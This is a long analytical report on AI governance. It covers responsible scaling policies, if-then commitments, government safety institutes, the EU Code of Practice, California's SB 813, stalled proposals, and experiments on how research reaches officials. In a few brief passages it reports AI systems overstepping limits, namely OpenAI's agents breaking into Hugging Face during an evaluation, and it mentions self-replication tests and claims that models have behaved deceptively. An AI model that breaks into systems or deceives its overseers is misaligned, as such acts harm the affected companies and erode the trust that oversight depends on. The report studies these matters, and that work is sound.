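Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy" on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the general idea and credited much of it to Christiano. Such a policy states which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until the protections improve. METR wanted each policy to name the dangerous capabilities, the protections they would require, the tests, the response to a bad result, and a way for outsiders to check. In its example, a company whose model could help terrorists build a biological weapon would have to keep users from getting that help and keep the model from being stolen. If it couldn't keep users from getting that help, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff.

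Karnofsky, who had led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and helped METR with its wording, generalized the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the company must have precautions Y in place and will delay if necessary. Such a rule was politically attractive because, as the paper explains, people can agree on it while disagreeing about whether the danger is close. Someone who expects no dangerous model for decades loses little by promising to act if one appears. Karnofsky was not a neutral observer, since he is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

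When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company had a threshold, called CBRN-3, for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model over this threshold would require the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, ASL-3. The company had modelled these levels loosely on the American rules for handling dangerous germs.

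Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks Anthropic uses as proxies for this capability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The participants produced only written plans, which are still far from a real attack.

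Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it had not concluded that it had. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the policy allowed the company to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. The precautions were stronger security against theft of the model and filters aimed at requests for help with these weapons. Anthropic had prepared them in advance, so the release went ahead. The company kept the right to relax them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

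Here the commitment changed what a company did, but only because the company had the precautions ready and could afford them. A model that needed protections nobody knew how to build would have been a much harder test of the commitment. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticized the company for changing an earlier promise before the launch. In reply, a reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its commitment, since it had never declared that the model had crossed the capability threshold. One weakness of the design is that a company that writes the rule, runs the test and interprets the result can usually find a way to say it has complied.

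The name was also contentious. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* includes the objection that "responsible scaling" assumes a company can keep scaling responsibly and should do so by default. *RSPs are pauses done right* defends the same policies as a more concrete proposal than the calls for an immediate pause. An official could hear the same policy described as permission to continue or as a promise to stop.

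### How governments took it up

METR's post shows whom the idea had reached by September 2023. METR had been consulting several parties, and the post's first footnote cited a speech by British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, a press release from a California state senator, and Anthropic's announcement. By the time of the Bletchley summit, the British government was advocating "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed this and repeated the company's pledge to pause "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures.

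Self-replication offers stronger evidence of the research's influence. Any government would worry about weapons and cyberattacks, but few officials would have thought to ask whether a language model could copy itself. OpenAI described ARC's test for this in March 2023. According to METR, several companies promised to test for "self-replication" in voluntary commitments that the White House announced that summer. Biden's executive order in October then required developers to report any relevant test results on four subjects, including self-replication, until NIST had written proper guidelines, according to Convergence Analysis. Science fiction and computer worms could have suggested the same worry, but ARC's work is the most likely source, given the order of events and the contacts between the testers, companies and officials.

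Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and testing advanced models was one of its three core functions. The American institute was part of NIST, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. Two governments now had their own testers, as Whittlestone and Clark had wanted. But the institutes depended on companies for access to models, and neither could stop a release.

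In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text closely resembled an if-then commitment. Companies would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks before the summit. A few months later, *The current state of RSPs* still counted three companies with something of the kind, with several others due to follow. The Seoul commitments therefore spread the practice well beyond the companies that had helped invent it, although each company still chose its own thresholds.

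### The people who carried it

The four people below all signed the May 2023 paper on extreme risks and later had a role in government.

| Co-author | Organisation in May 2023 | Later public role |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the British institute; AI adviser to the prime minister |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety at the American institute |
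| Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI | Vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal and Mila | Chair of a working group on the same code |

Anderljung's case is the best documented. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that he served as a vice-chair in drawing up the part of the code for the most capable models, and that GovAI's researchers gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks in the same year. So a small organisation was advising companies on their frameworks while one of its senior staff helped decide what the EU would expect a framework to contain. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another vice-chair, had helped set up the British institute as a government adviser and later joined Anthropic.

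These careers explain how the idea could move so quickly, and they fit Dafoe's view that a field influences policy largely by training advisers. They also make agreement between the documents weaker evidence, because a research paper, a company policy and a government code may all record the same group's judgement. The hiring could also have followed the demand, since a government that had already decided to test AI models would look for people who knew how, and in 2023 there were very few of them. Convergence Analysis could name only one reputable outside organisation, METR, that was developing such tests for the most capable models.

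### The European duty

Convergence Analysis found in early 2024 that no major legislation used tests for dangerous capabilities, and called the available tools insufficient. The AI Act came close to using such tests a few months later. Article 55 requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect "the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify a capability or a score at which the company must stop.

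The law also relied on methods that hardly existed. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared it with the technical literature and found no clear way to carry out such evaluations comprehensively and reliably. For many risks there was no test. Legislators had put the idea into law faster than researchers could make it work. Anka Reuel then became a vice-chair for the Code of Practice, in the same working group as Anderljung, and so helped to fill the gap she had described.

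The Code, published in July 2025, comes much closer to a full if-then commitment. A company that signs must write a safety framework, define levels of risk partly by what a model can do, and test the model against them. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add precautions, restrict the model, or keep it off the market. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. These provisions cover nearly everything Shevlane and his co-authors asked policymakers for in 2023.

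Signing is voluntary, however, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, although the Commission can challenge them. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules before August 2026. The EU has therefore adopted the consequence of a failed test in writing, but it is still unknown whether the EU will enforce it against a company.

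### The word, the practice and the consequence

In 2025 the British and American governments dropped "Safety" from the names of their AI institutes, but both institutes kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. The British institute replaced the word with "Security" in February, and ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The new names presented the work as defence against enemies or as a service to industry, which suited governments that had turned against "AI safety" as a cause. Someone who searched only for the old phrase would wrongly conclude that governments had abandoned the idea.

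Testing for dangerous capabilities has also grown outside government. METR now works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2026 METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies provide the access and computing credit it needs. That is better than the company-funded schemes Whittlestone and Clark had feared, but METR still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because it can only do this work when they invite it.

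The pledge to pause if tests showed danger has survived least well. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with a "comprehensive rewrite" based on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

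METR had foreseen this problem in 2023. Its post allowed a developer to continue if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk, but only after it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. The original idea therefore included an exception for competition, but it was meant for an emergency. In a close race between several companies, the condition that Semafor described could apply most of the time.

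*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* adds a different complaint. If people had written down in 2020 what would make them halt AI development, many would have listed deceptive behaviour. The post argues that models have since done this and other things people would have listed, or come close, and nobody has halted. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on an imagined list. People can also have good reasons to change a threshold, such as learning that an ability is less dangerous than it sounded.

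Some companies have stopped work for safety reasons. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But that pause followed a real break-in, and an if-then commitment is supposed to make a company act before harm occurs. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company. According to the ANI news report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators should find dangerous capabilities sooner and make them harder to hide, but the pledge does not specify what a company must do after a bad result.

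Governments still know less than the 2021 proposal called for. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) urged them to require reports on capabilities and incidents. It warned that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

### Did voluntary commitments delay the law?

Critics within the AI safety movement argue that if-then commitments were a harmful diversion. Many advocates worked on tests and company policies in 2023, when they could have been telling legislators that AI was advancing too fast and asking for liability rules or limits on data centres. On this view, a promise to act later gave officials a reason to wait, and nobody could measure well enough whether the condition for acting had been met. Companies then abandoned the promise when keeping it would have hurt their business. *There is a solution to AI's existential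 risk problem* raises a related doubt about whether anyone can race to the brink of disaster and still stop there.

Some of this worry dates back to when the policies began. METR edited its post a month after publication because readers feared that it presented voluntary policies as a good substitute for regulation. In the new text, METR called the policies a first step and said it did not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future". It had already described them in the original post as practice for later rules.

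Defenders reply that there was little political support for direct limits, and that the policies gave legislators something to codify. The laws partly support this. Company policies had little influence on Article 55, because negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, less than three months after Anthropic published the first such policy. Research on evaluation is a more plausible source. But the Code of Practice has the structure of a company framework, including the thresholds and the decision whether to proceed. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework with capability thresholds and to follow it. Its author, Scott Wiener, was the state senator whose press release METR had cited in 2023. GovAI expects much of its work on frameworks in 2026 to be about complying with the laws of California, New York and the EU, which is roughly the path that Barnes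 had planned.

But California made the document compulsory and left out the duty to stop, so a company there can comply by publishing modest promises and keeping them. If legislators copy what companies already do, they will also leave out whatever those companies leave out. If Anthropic had weakened its pledge before the EU wrote its code, the drafters would have had a less demanding example to work from.

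The charge that voluntary commitments delayed legislation is harder to check. The European law passed on roughly the schedule its negotiators had set. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, a year after the first company policies. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and his main objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Neither case suggests that voluntary commitments held up a bill. They could have delayed legislation earlier, if advocates who were busy with company policies in 2023 never drafted bills they would otherwise have proposed, but that would not appear in legislative records.

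## Which AI governance ideas stalled or arrived late?

Compute thresholds, the term "frontier AI" and dangerous-capability tests all reached governments, and in each case some of the researchers behind the idea had taken official jobs. These successes alone don't show that such moves carry ideas into policy, because the ideas that failed may have had equally well-placed researchers behind them.

Looking only at proposals that became policy can be misleading. Suppose researchers make 40 proposals, 30 from authors with contacts in government and 10 from authors without them. Three of the 30 become policy, as does one of the 10. Three-quarters of the successful proposals come from authors with contacts, but the success rate is 10 percent in both groups, so there is no sign that contacts helped.

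Nobody has a full list of failed AI proposals. The closest thing is a catalogue of eleven "orphaned" policies by Jason Green-Lowe, former director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group. He published it as Mass_Driver in the series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (Green-Lowe, 2025). He calls a policy orphaned if it is a good idea that nobody has worked out in detail or championed in politics. The catalogue includes the windfall clause, antitrust waivers and an AI incident hotline. Green-Lowe compiled it to argue for more advocacy, so it isn't a random sample. A policy that looks orphaned one year can also be adopted the next.

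### The windfall clause

In 2020 the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits, measured relative to world economic output. One percent of that output is now more than a trillion dollars a year, far more than any company has ever earned. Under the suggested scale, the share given away would rise with profits, as in income tax brackets. A company that thinks such profits very unlikely gives up little by making the promise, so it should be easier to persuade before it gets rich.

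The proposal has long been discussed as a way to share the gains from AI, but Green-Lowe found in 2025 that nobody had drafted a clause that a company could put in its charter, or tried to persuade a particular company to adopt one. It has attracted few organised opponents, probably because no company has had to fight it. One practical objection is that it isn't clear who could sue if a company broke its promise to humanity at large.

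OpenAI had adopted something similar in 2019, a year before the paper, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A promise to give up distant profits costs little at first but becomes expensive as the profits get closer, and a company that can change its own structure can then get out of it. That weakens the case for signing early unless the promise is legally very hard to undo.

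Jade Leung, who later advised the British prime minister, and Allan Dafoe, who joined Google DeepMind, one of the companies that could have signed such a clause, helped write the paper. If such contacts were enough to turn an idea into policy, the windfall clause should have made much more progress.

### Antitrust waivers

According to Green-Lowe, the Institute for Law & AI proposed in 2021 that the American government issue a waiver promising not to prosecute AI developers for meeting to discuss minimum safety standards. If competing developers agree not to release models until the models pass a certain safety test, they might protect the public, but they can also look like a cartel because they are jointly delaying their products.

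Cybersecurity offered a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption. Green-Lowe reported that nobody had even drafted a letter on AI for the head of the antitrust division to sign. The Justice Department does not appear to have issued a waiver since.

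It is uncertain how much a waiver would change. Green-Lowe thought the general view was that companies did not really fear prosecution over safety standards. But some, such as Google, were already fighting other antitrust cases, which gave their executives an excuse to tell engineers not to pursue an agreement. A waiver would remove that excuse. It would also let the largest companies coordinate, so researchers who see those companies' market power as the main problem would have good reason to oppose it.

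The proposal has since become more relevant because Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Antitrust lawyers are most suspicious of this kind of restraint among competitors.

### From regulatory markets to SB 813

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets in 2019. They restate the argument in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Legislatures and regulators, they argue, struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough, but if industry writes the requirements instead, private companies make choices about values that a democratically accountable body should make. Under their proposal, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. These regulators compete for the business of AI companies, each of which must buy services from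 one of them. The government checks the regulators' results and can withdraw a licence.

The idea stayed mainly in academic and policy writing for about five years, then gained the support of Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate donations. Early in 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California with Fathom's backing. The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Private Governance* presented the bill as the proposal of Hadfield and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman. Hadfield also signed Fathom's *Open Letter* to legislators in support of the bill. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*, which reproduces a press release.

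This is good evidence that the first version descended from regulatory markets. But the bill had already dropped a central part of the idea, because no company would have to use a private regulator. Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary system. To attract companies, the bill offered them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) shows. By May, the immunity had been reduced to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

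The bill stalled that year. Freedman told Axios, in *Bill spotlight* (2025), that a refined version would follow in 2026 with a different kind of legal protection. The January text would have set up a state commission to approve "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would certify AI systems. The Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists only Fathom and 21 individuals in support. Nine groups opposed it, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the industry association TechNet, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies. TechNet objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives and sufficient guardrails".

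| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the private bodies | What a company would gain |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Immunity from civil claims over a certified system |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | A certificate, with no legal protection in the Senate's summary |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | An audit that a court may consider, but that doesn't settle the case |

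Legislators made further changes over the summer. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which IVOs would be "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. The final bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate 37 to 0. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes no commission or certificates for AI systems. By January 2028, the agency must decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs and what would make them lose that status. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Under the law, no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to,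 but not conclusive of" the outcome.

Clark and Hadfield's 2019 proposal for regulatory markets called for the government to set outcomes for AI safety and make companies pay a private regulator to reach them. California has kept the official approval of private experts, but it sets standards for the auditors instead, and companies don't have to use an auditor. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) still treats regulatory markets as something to be built, and discusses them alongside registration schemes for frontier models and AI agents.

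McNerney's office gave the law a different origin. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, it said the law "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's expert panel, and mentioned neither Clark nor Hadfield. The panel did recommend independent assessment, so this account fits the enacted law quite well. It fits the bill's beginnings less well, because the panel published its draft report on 18 March 2025, only eight days before the date of the version that offered immunity, and Fathom had been developing its model separately. Hadfield had also reviewed the panel's draft, so the two origins are not fully independent. The bill probably started from regulatory markets and was gradually amended into something closer to the panel's advice.

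Newsom signed a companion law the same day, AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### The incident hotline

Green-Lowe traces the proposal for an AI incident hotline to a 2024 article by Lawfare and Brookings. The proposal was modeled on the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI system caused an incident that one government might mistake for an attack by the other, officials could use the hotline to explain what had happened before anyone retaliated.

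Hardly anyone opposes this in principle, but Green-Lowe found that nobody had settled the details. Someone has to decide who answers the line, what authority they have and which incidents justify a call. The operators would need to recognise a faked voice or an AI system misusing the line, and to keep it working during a cyberattack. They would also need a plan for the other side not answering. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a hotline since 2008, although Green-Lowe thought the two countries seemed to lack even a basic military one. Even with this hotline, the Chinese side declined an American request for a call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

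On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents along with the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The announcement alone can't show whether the channel will work in an emergency.

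The channel resembles the 2024 proposal, but that is weak evidence that the proposal influenced it. Anyone who knows the history of the cold war could think of a hotline, and the two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. To show influence, a historian would need a memo, a meeting or an official's account that connects the article to the negotiators. It is safer to say that the idea arrived and that nobody has documented how.

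### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe argues that some policy ideas are orphaned because, unlike technical ideas, they tend not to spread without much help. Engineers will adopt a good safety technique because they want their systems to work, but companies that expect to lose from a policy will fight it, and officials have almost no time to consider it.

He illustrates the shortage of time with a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year. She covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 proposals about AI, each gets one hour a year. He reckons interruptions reduce that to 20 or 30 minutes of real attention. The figures are invented, but the conclusion is plausible. A long paper that weighs several options without choosing one will probably go unread.

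He then used public websites and LinkedIn to count the people doing each kind of work. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own staff of ten, who he expected would soon lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. When he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy themselves, he got roughly 180 researchers and 65 advocates, slightly under three to one. He classified people largely by job title and did not publish the list, though he offered to show it to some people on request. The imbalance is probably real, but the exact figures are not reliable.

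Green-Lowe ranks AI governance work by how close it is to a government decision. Government action comes first, followed by advocacy, drafting policies, commentary on other people's proposals, and finally theory and forecasting. He thinks most of the field's research falls into the last two groups and wants many researchers to become advocates or at least drafters. Drafting also uncovers problems that a literature review would miss. When CAIP wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new office. CAIP then learned that NIST, the standards agency, did not want to enforce anything, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

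He had an obvious stake in this conclusion. The series opened by asking for donations to CAIP, which most large AI safety funders had declined to fund. Two later posts argue that those funders need different staff.

A year later Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), made a similar argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026). He thinks the best practices already exist and that companies and governments fail to apply them because few senior policymakers have had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. One of his examples is screening DNA orders to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended it for years and Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but American law still doesn't require it. He also cites figures showing that 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings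 on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

Segerie would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. His ratio of 3.6 comes from Green-Lowe, so it is not an independent estimate. His team also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation and found one that contained the word "takeover". After publication, a reader used an AI model to check the submissions for meaning rather than for that word, and found 108, about 7 percent, that raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie added a correction but maintained that fewer than 1 percent explicitly discussed human extinction or a comparable disaster. He told readers to "discount accordingly" because his organisation does this kind of work.

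In June 2026 Segerie published a post about the part of AI governance that outsiders rarely see. He estimated that 70 percent of CeSIA's work was invisible, such as private memos to a single official. He argued that two or three people in the French executive matter more for AI than the whole parliament, and that the way to reach them is to help with whatever they are working on until they start asking for advice. A reader who works with French AI policy doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes the post mentioned. Segerie agreed that credit was hard to assign and edited the post to say that CeSIA had been absent from most of the relevant meetings. The reader also pointed out that poor private advocacy may go uncorrected for years because nobody can criticise advice they never see.

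### Replies to the case for advocacy

The economist Milton Friedman argued that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas lying around. One of Segerie's readers suggested that AI policy might work the same way, with plans useful mostly after events have changed the politics. Segerie partly agreed, but replied that officials pick up plans that already have champions and come from people they trust. Green-Lowe has said that CAIP's strategy was mainly to have legislation ready for a crisis. The two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest, since a prepared plan needs both someone to write it and someone to take it to officials.

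Other critics worry that successful advocacy could do harm. Segerie reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks early regulation could lock in the wrong approach. Segerie's reply depends on his belief that catastrophe is quite likely, and someone who thinks it much less likely has less reason to accept a flawed law. Advocacy can also tie an idea to one political party. A commenter on Green-Lowe's series argued that Biden's executive order turned Republicans against AI safety rules that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe thought Republican opposition was shallower than that, but agreed that advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties.

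The history of compute thresholds is a problem for his ranking. OpenAI's 2018 measurement of training runs was, by his standard, about as far from a decision as research can get, yet the later thresholds depended on that kind of measurement. Ranking research by its distance from decisions suits instrumental use, but it undervalues work that creates the options advocates later promote.

### What went with adoption

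| Proposal | Specific draft | Sponsor in office | Industry's position | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Profit brackets, but no charter language | None | No company adopted it | None that made it urgent |
| Antitrust waiver | None by 2025 | None | Companies could benefit | None that made it urgent |
| Regulatory markets | A full bill, rewritten several times | Senator McNerney | Opposed in January 2026; the final law leaves audits optional | Passed after the July attack on Hugging Face |
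| Incident hotline | No detailed public plan by 2025 | The two governments | Consent not needed | Announced after the same attack |

Having a sponsor is the only feature that clearly separates the two proposals that advanced from the two that stalled. This is less informative than it seems, because a government can hardly adopt anything unless someone in office backs it. How each proposal found its sponsor matters more. SB 813 found one through a well-organised non-profit that kept working after the bill stalled, which supports the arguments of Green-Lowe and Segerie. It is not yet known how the hotline proposal found its sponsor.

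Detailed drafting helped SB 813 but doesn't seem to have been necessary for the hotline, perhaps because two governments can announce a channel and fill in the details later. Even a detailed proposal with a sponsor can fail. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney proposed a new Commerce Department office much like the one CAIP had settled on, but he left the Senate a few weeks later and the proposal did not become law.

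The antitrust waiver would give companies more freedom, but industry consent alone has not advanced it, and it still has no champion. In California, industry resistance may have influenced what the law contains. Each version asked less of companies or offered them less, until they had little to oppose. As of early October 2026, none of the four proposals has placed a new duty on an AI developer. SB 813 is a success if measured by laws passed, but Clark and Hadfield could reasonably say that nobody has yet tried their idea.

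The effect of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is hard to isolate. SB 813 had already been in the legislature for more than a year by then, and the attack had no visible effect on the windfall clause. But it may have made the final votes on SB 813 easier, and at the signing McNerney cited that week's news about the dangers of AI agents.

The best evidence for having ideas ready is the executive order Newsom issued on 18 September, nine days after signing the law. It brought some of the law's deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies. That would be much closer to the supervision Clark and Hadfield wanted, and the governor could propose it quickly because the legislature had just defined what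 an IVO was.

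## Do experiments show that research and framing change what policymakers attend to?

Experiments can give better evidence of how research affects officials than the history of compute thresholds can, because nobody can observe what officials would have done about thresholds without the research. In an experiment, chance decides which officials hear about the research, and researchers can compare them with officials who don't. Such experiments are rare because officials are few and busy, and only one of the main ones concerns AI.

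### Emails to state legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether stories or facts about AI get more attention from legislators. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States.

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. The control emails only introduced the think tank. Each email also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. The emails invited legislators to a webinar in December. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it.

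Engagement was 28 percent higher with expert information than with the control email, and 34 percent higher with a story. The researchers treat these two results as equal. Both are relative increases, so if 100 offices in every 1,000 had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the story. Research on other subjects also suggests that stories increase engagement. Elizabeth Long and her colleagues at Penn State found that policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use when the sender described their own experience of it.

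The ethical and competitive frames did equally well, and *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this held for both parties. Framing could still have an effect, because the experiment tested whether a frame attracts attention, but not what legislators concluded after reading. Two legislators could click equally readily on emails about China and about wrongful arrest, then write very different bills.

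By contrast, Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) found that the public's tweets about AI ethics did not lead those of members of Congress. A state legislator may respond to an ethical argument from a think tank even if a member of Congress would not notice the same argument in the public's tweets.

Several steps separate a click from a place on the agenda, and an office can drop the subject at any of them. The person who clicks may be an assistant, who has to read the page and mention it to the legislator. The legislator then has to decide that AI deserves time that would otherwise go to schools or roads, and persuade enough colleagues for a committee to hold a hearing. The control offices also heard from an organisation that works on AI, so the experiment compared ways of asking for attention and did not measure what would have happened if nobody had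 written.

Legislative offices in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more, which suggests that outreach works better before a legislature has settled views. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislatures that most need outside information are often least able to use it.

### News stories on random dates

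An issue can also reach officials through the public. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish certain stories at randomly chosen times. A few outlets at a time agreed to write about the same subject, but they kept control of what they wrote. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks, randomly chose one for publication, and compared discussion on Twitter in the two weeks.

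The stories produced about 13,166 additional posts on the broad policy area over the week. That equals 62.7 percent of a normal day's discussion, or an increase of about 9 percent when spread over seven days. This is a large effect for a few small outlets, and because the dates were random, some other event is unlikely to have caused the posts.

But the researchers measured the public agenda for only a week and did not check whether any official paid attention. People who post about politics are also not typical of the public. The result supports only the first step in a longer argument, in which a journalist reports an idea from research, readers discuss it and politicians eventually respond.

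### Mayors and tax reminders

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) traced the effect of research through to government decisions. The researchers worked with Brazil's confederation of municipalities, which holds conventions for thousands of local politicians. Brazilian mayors have a lot of control over local policy, so a mayor who changes her mind can often act on it.

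In late 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A presenter explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked in several trials. In Peru, for example, a letter had increased compliance by 10 percent. Mayors who came also received a printed summary. The other 937 mayors could attend everything at the convention except this session.

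Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81 percent of them. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points.

Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent attended, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. The researchers therefore compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then attributed the difference to those who attended. An effect of 10 points among attenders implies a difference of just under 4 points between the two groups. A simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the true effect on attenders could be much smaller or larger than 10 points.

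The session seems to have done more than remind mayors that tax compliance mattered. A reminder should have led them to adopt other measures too, but the researchers found no increase in the use of financial incentives for paying on time. The mayors' tax officials, who had not been invited, also came to believe more strongly in the letters, so the finding had spread at least from the mayors to them. A bare recommendation from the same presenter might still have worked as well as the evidence did.

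In a separate experiment, 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in return for the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimate roughly a third of the way towards it, and put more weight on larger studies. About a quarter did not change their estimate. Officials showed no sign of giving more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought, but the experiment measured their beliefs only minutes after they saw the results.

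The studies of reminder letters were available to the mayors before the convention, but many acted only after someone presented the findings. This supports Green-Lowe and Segerie's argument that research needs people to take it to officials. But the researchers had chosen a policy that was cheap, easy to introduce and not politically sensitive, and a law on AI models is none of these. The mayors' use of the research was also instrumental, and Hjort and his co-authors say their paper does not capture research that works "by gradually changing ways of thinking".

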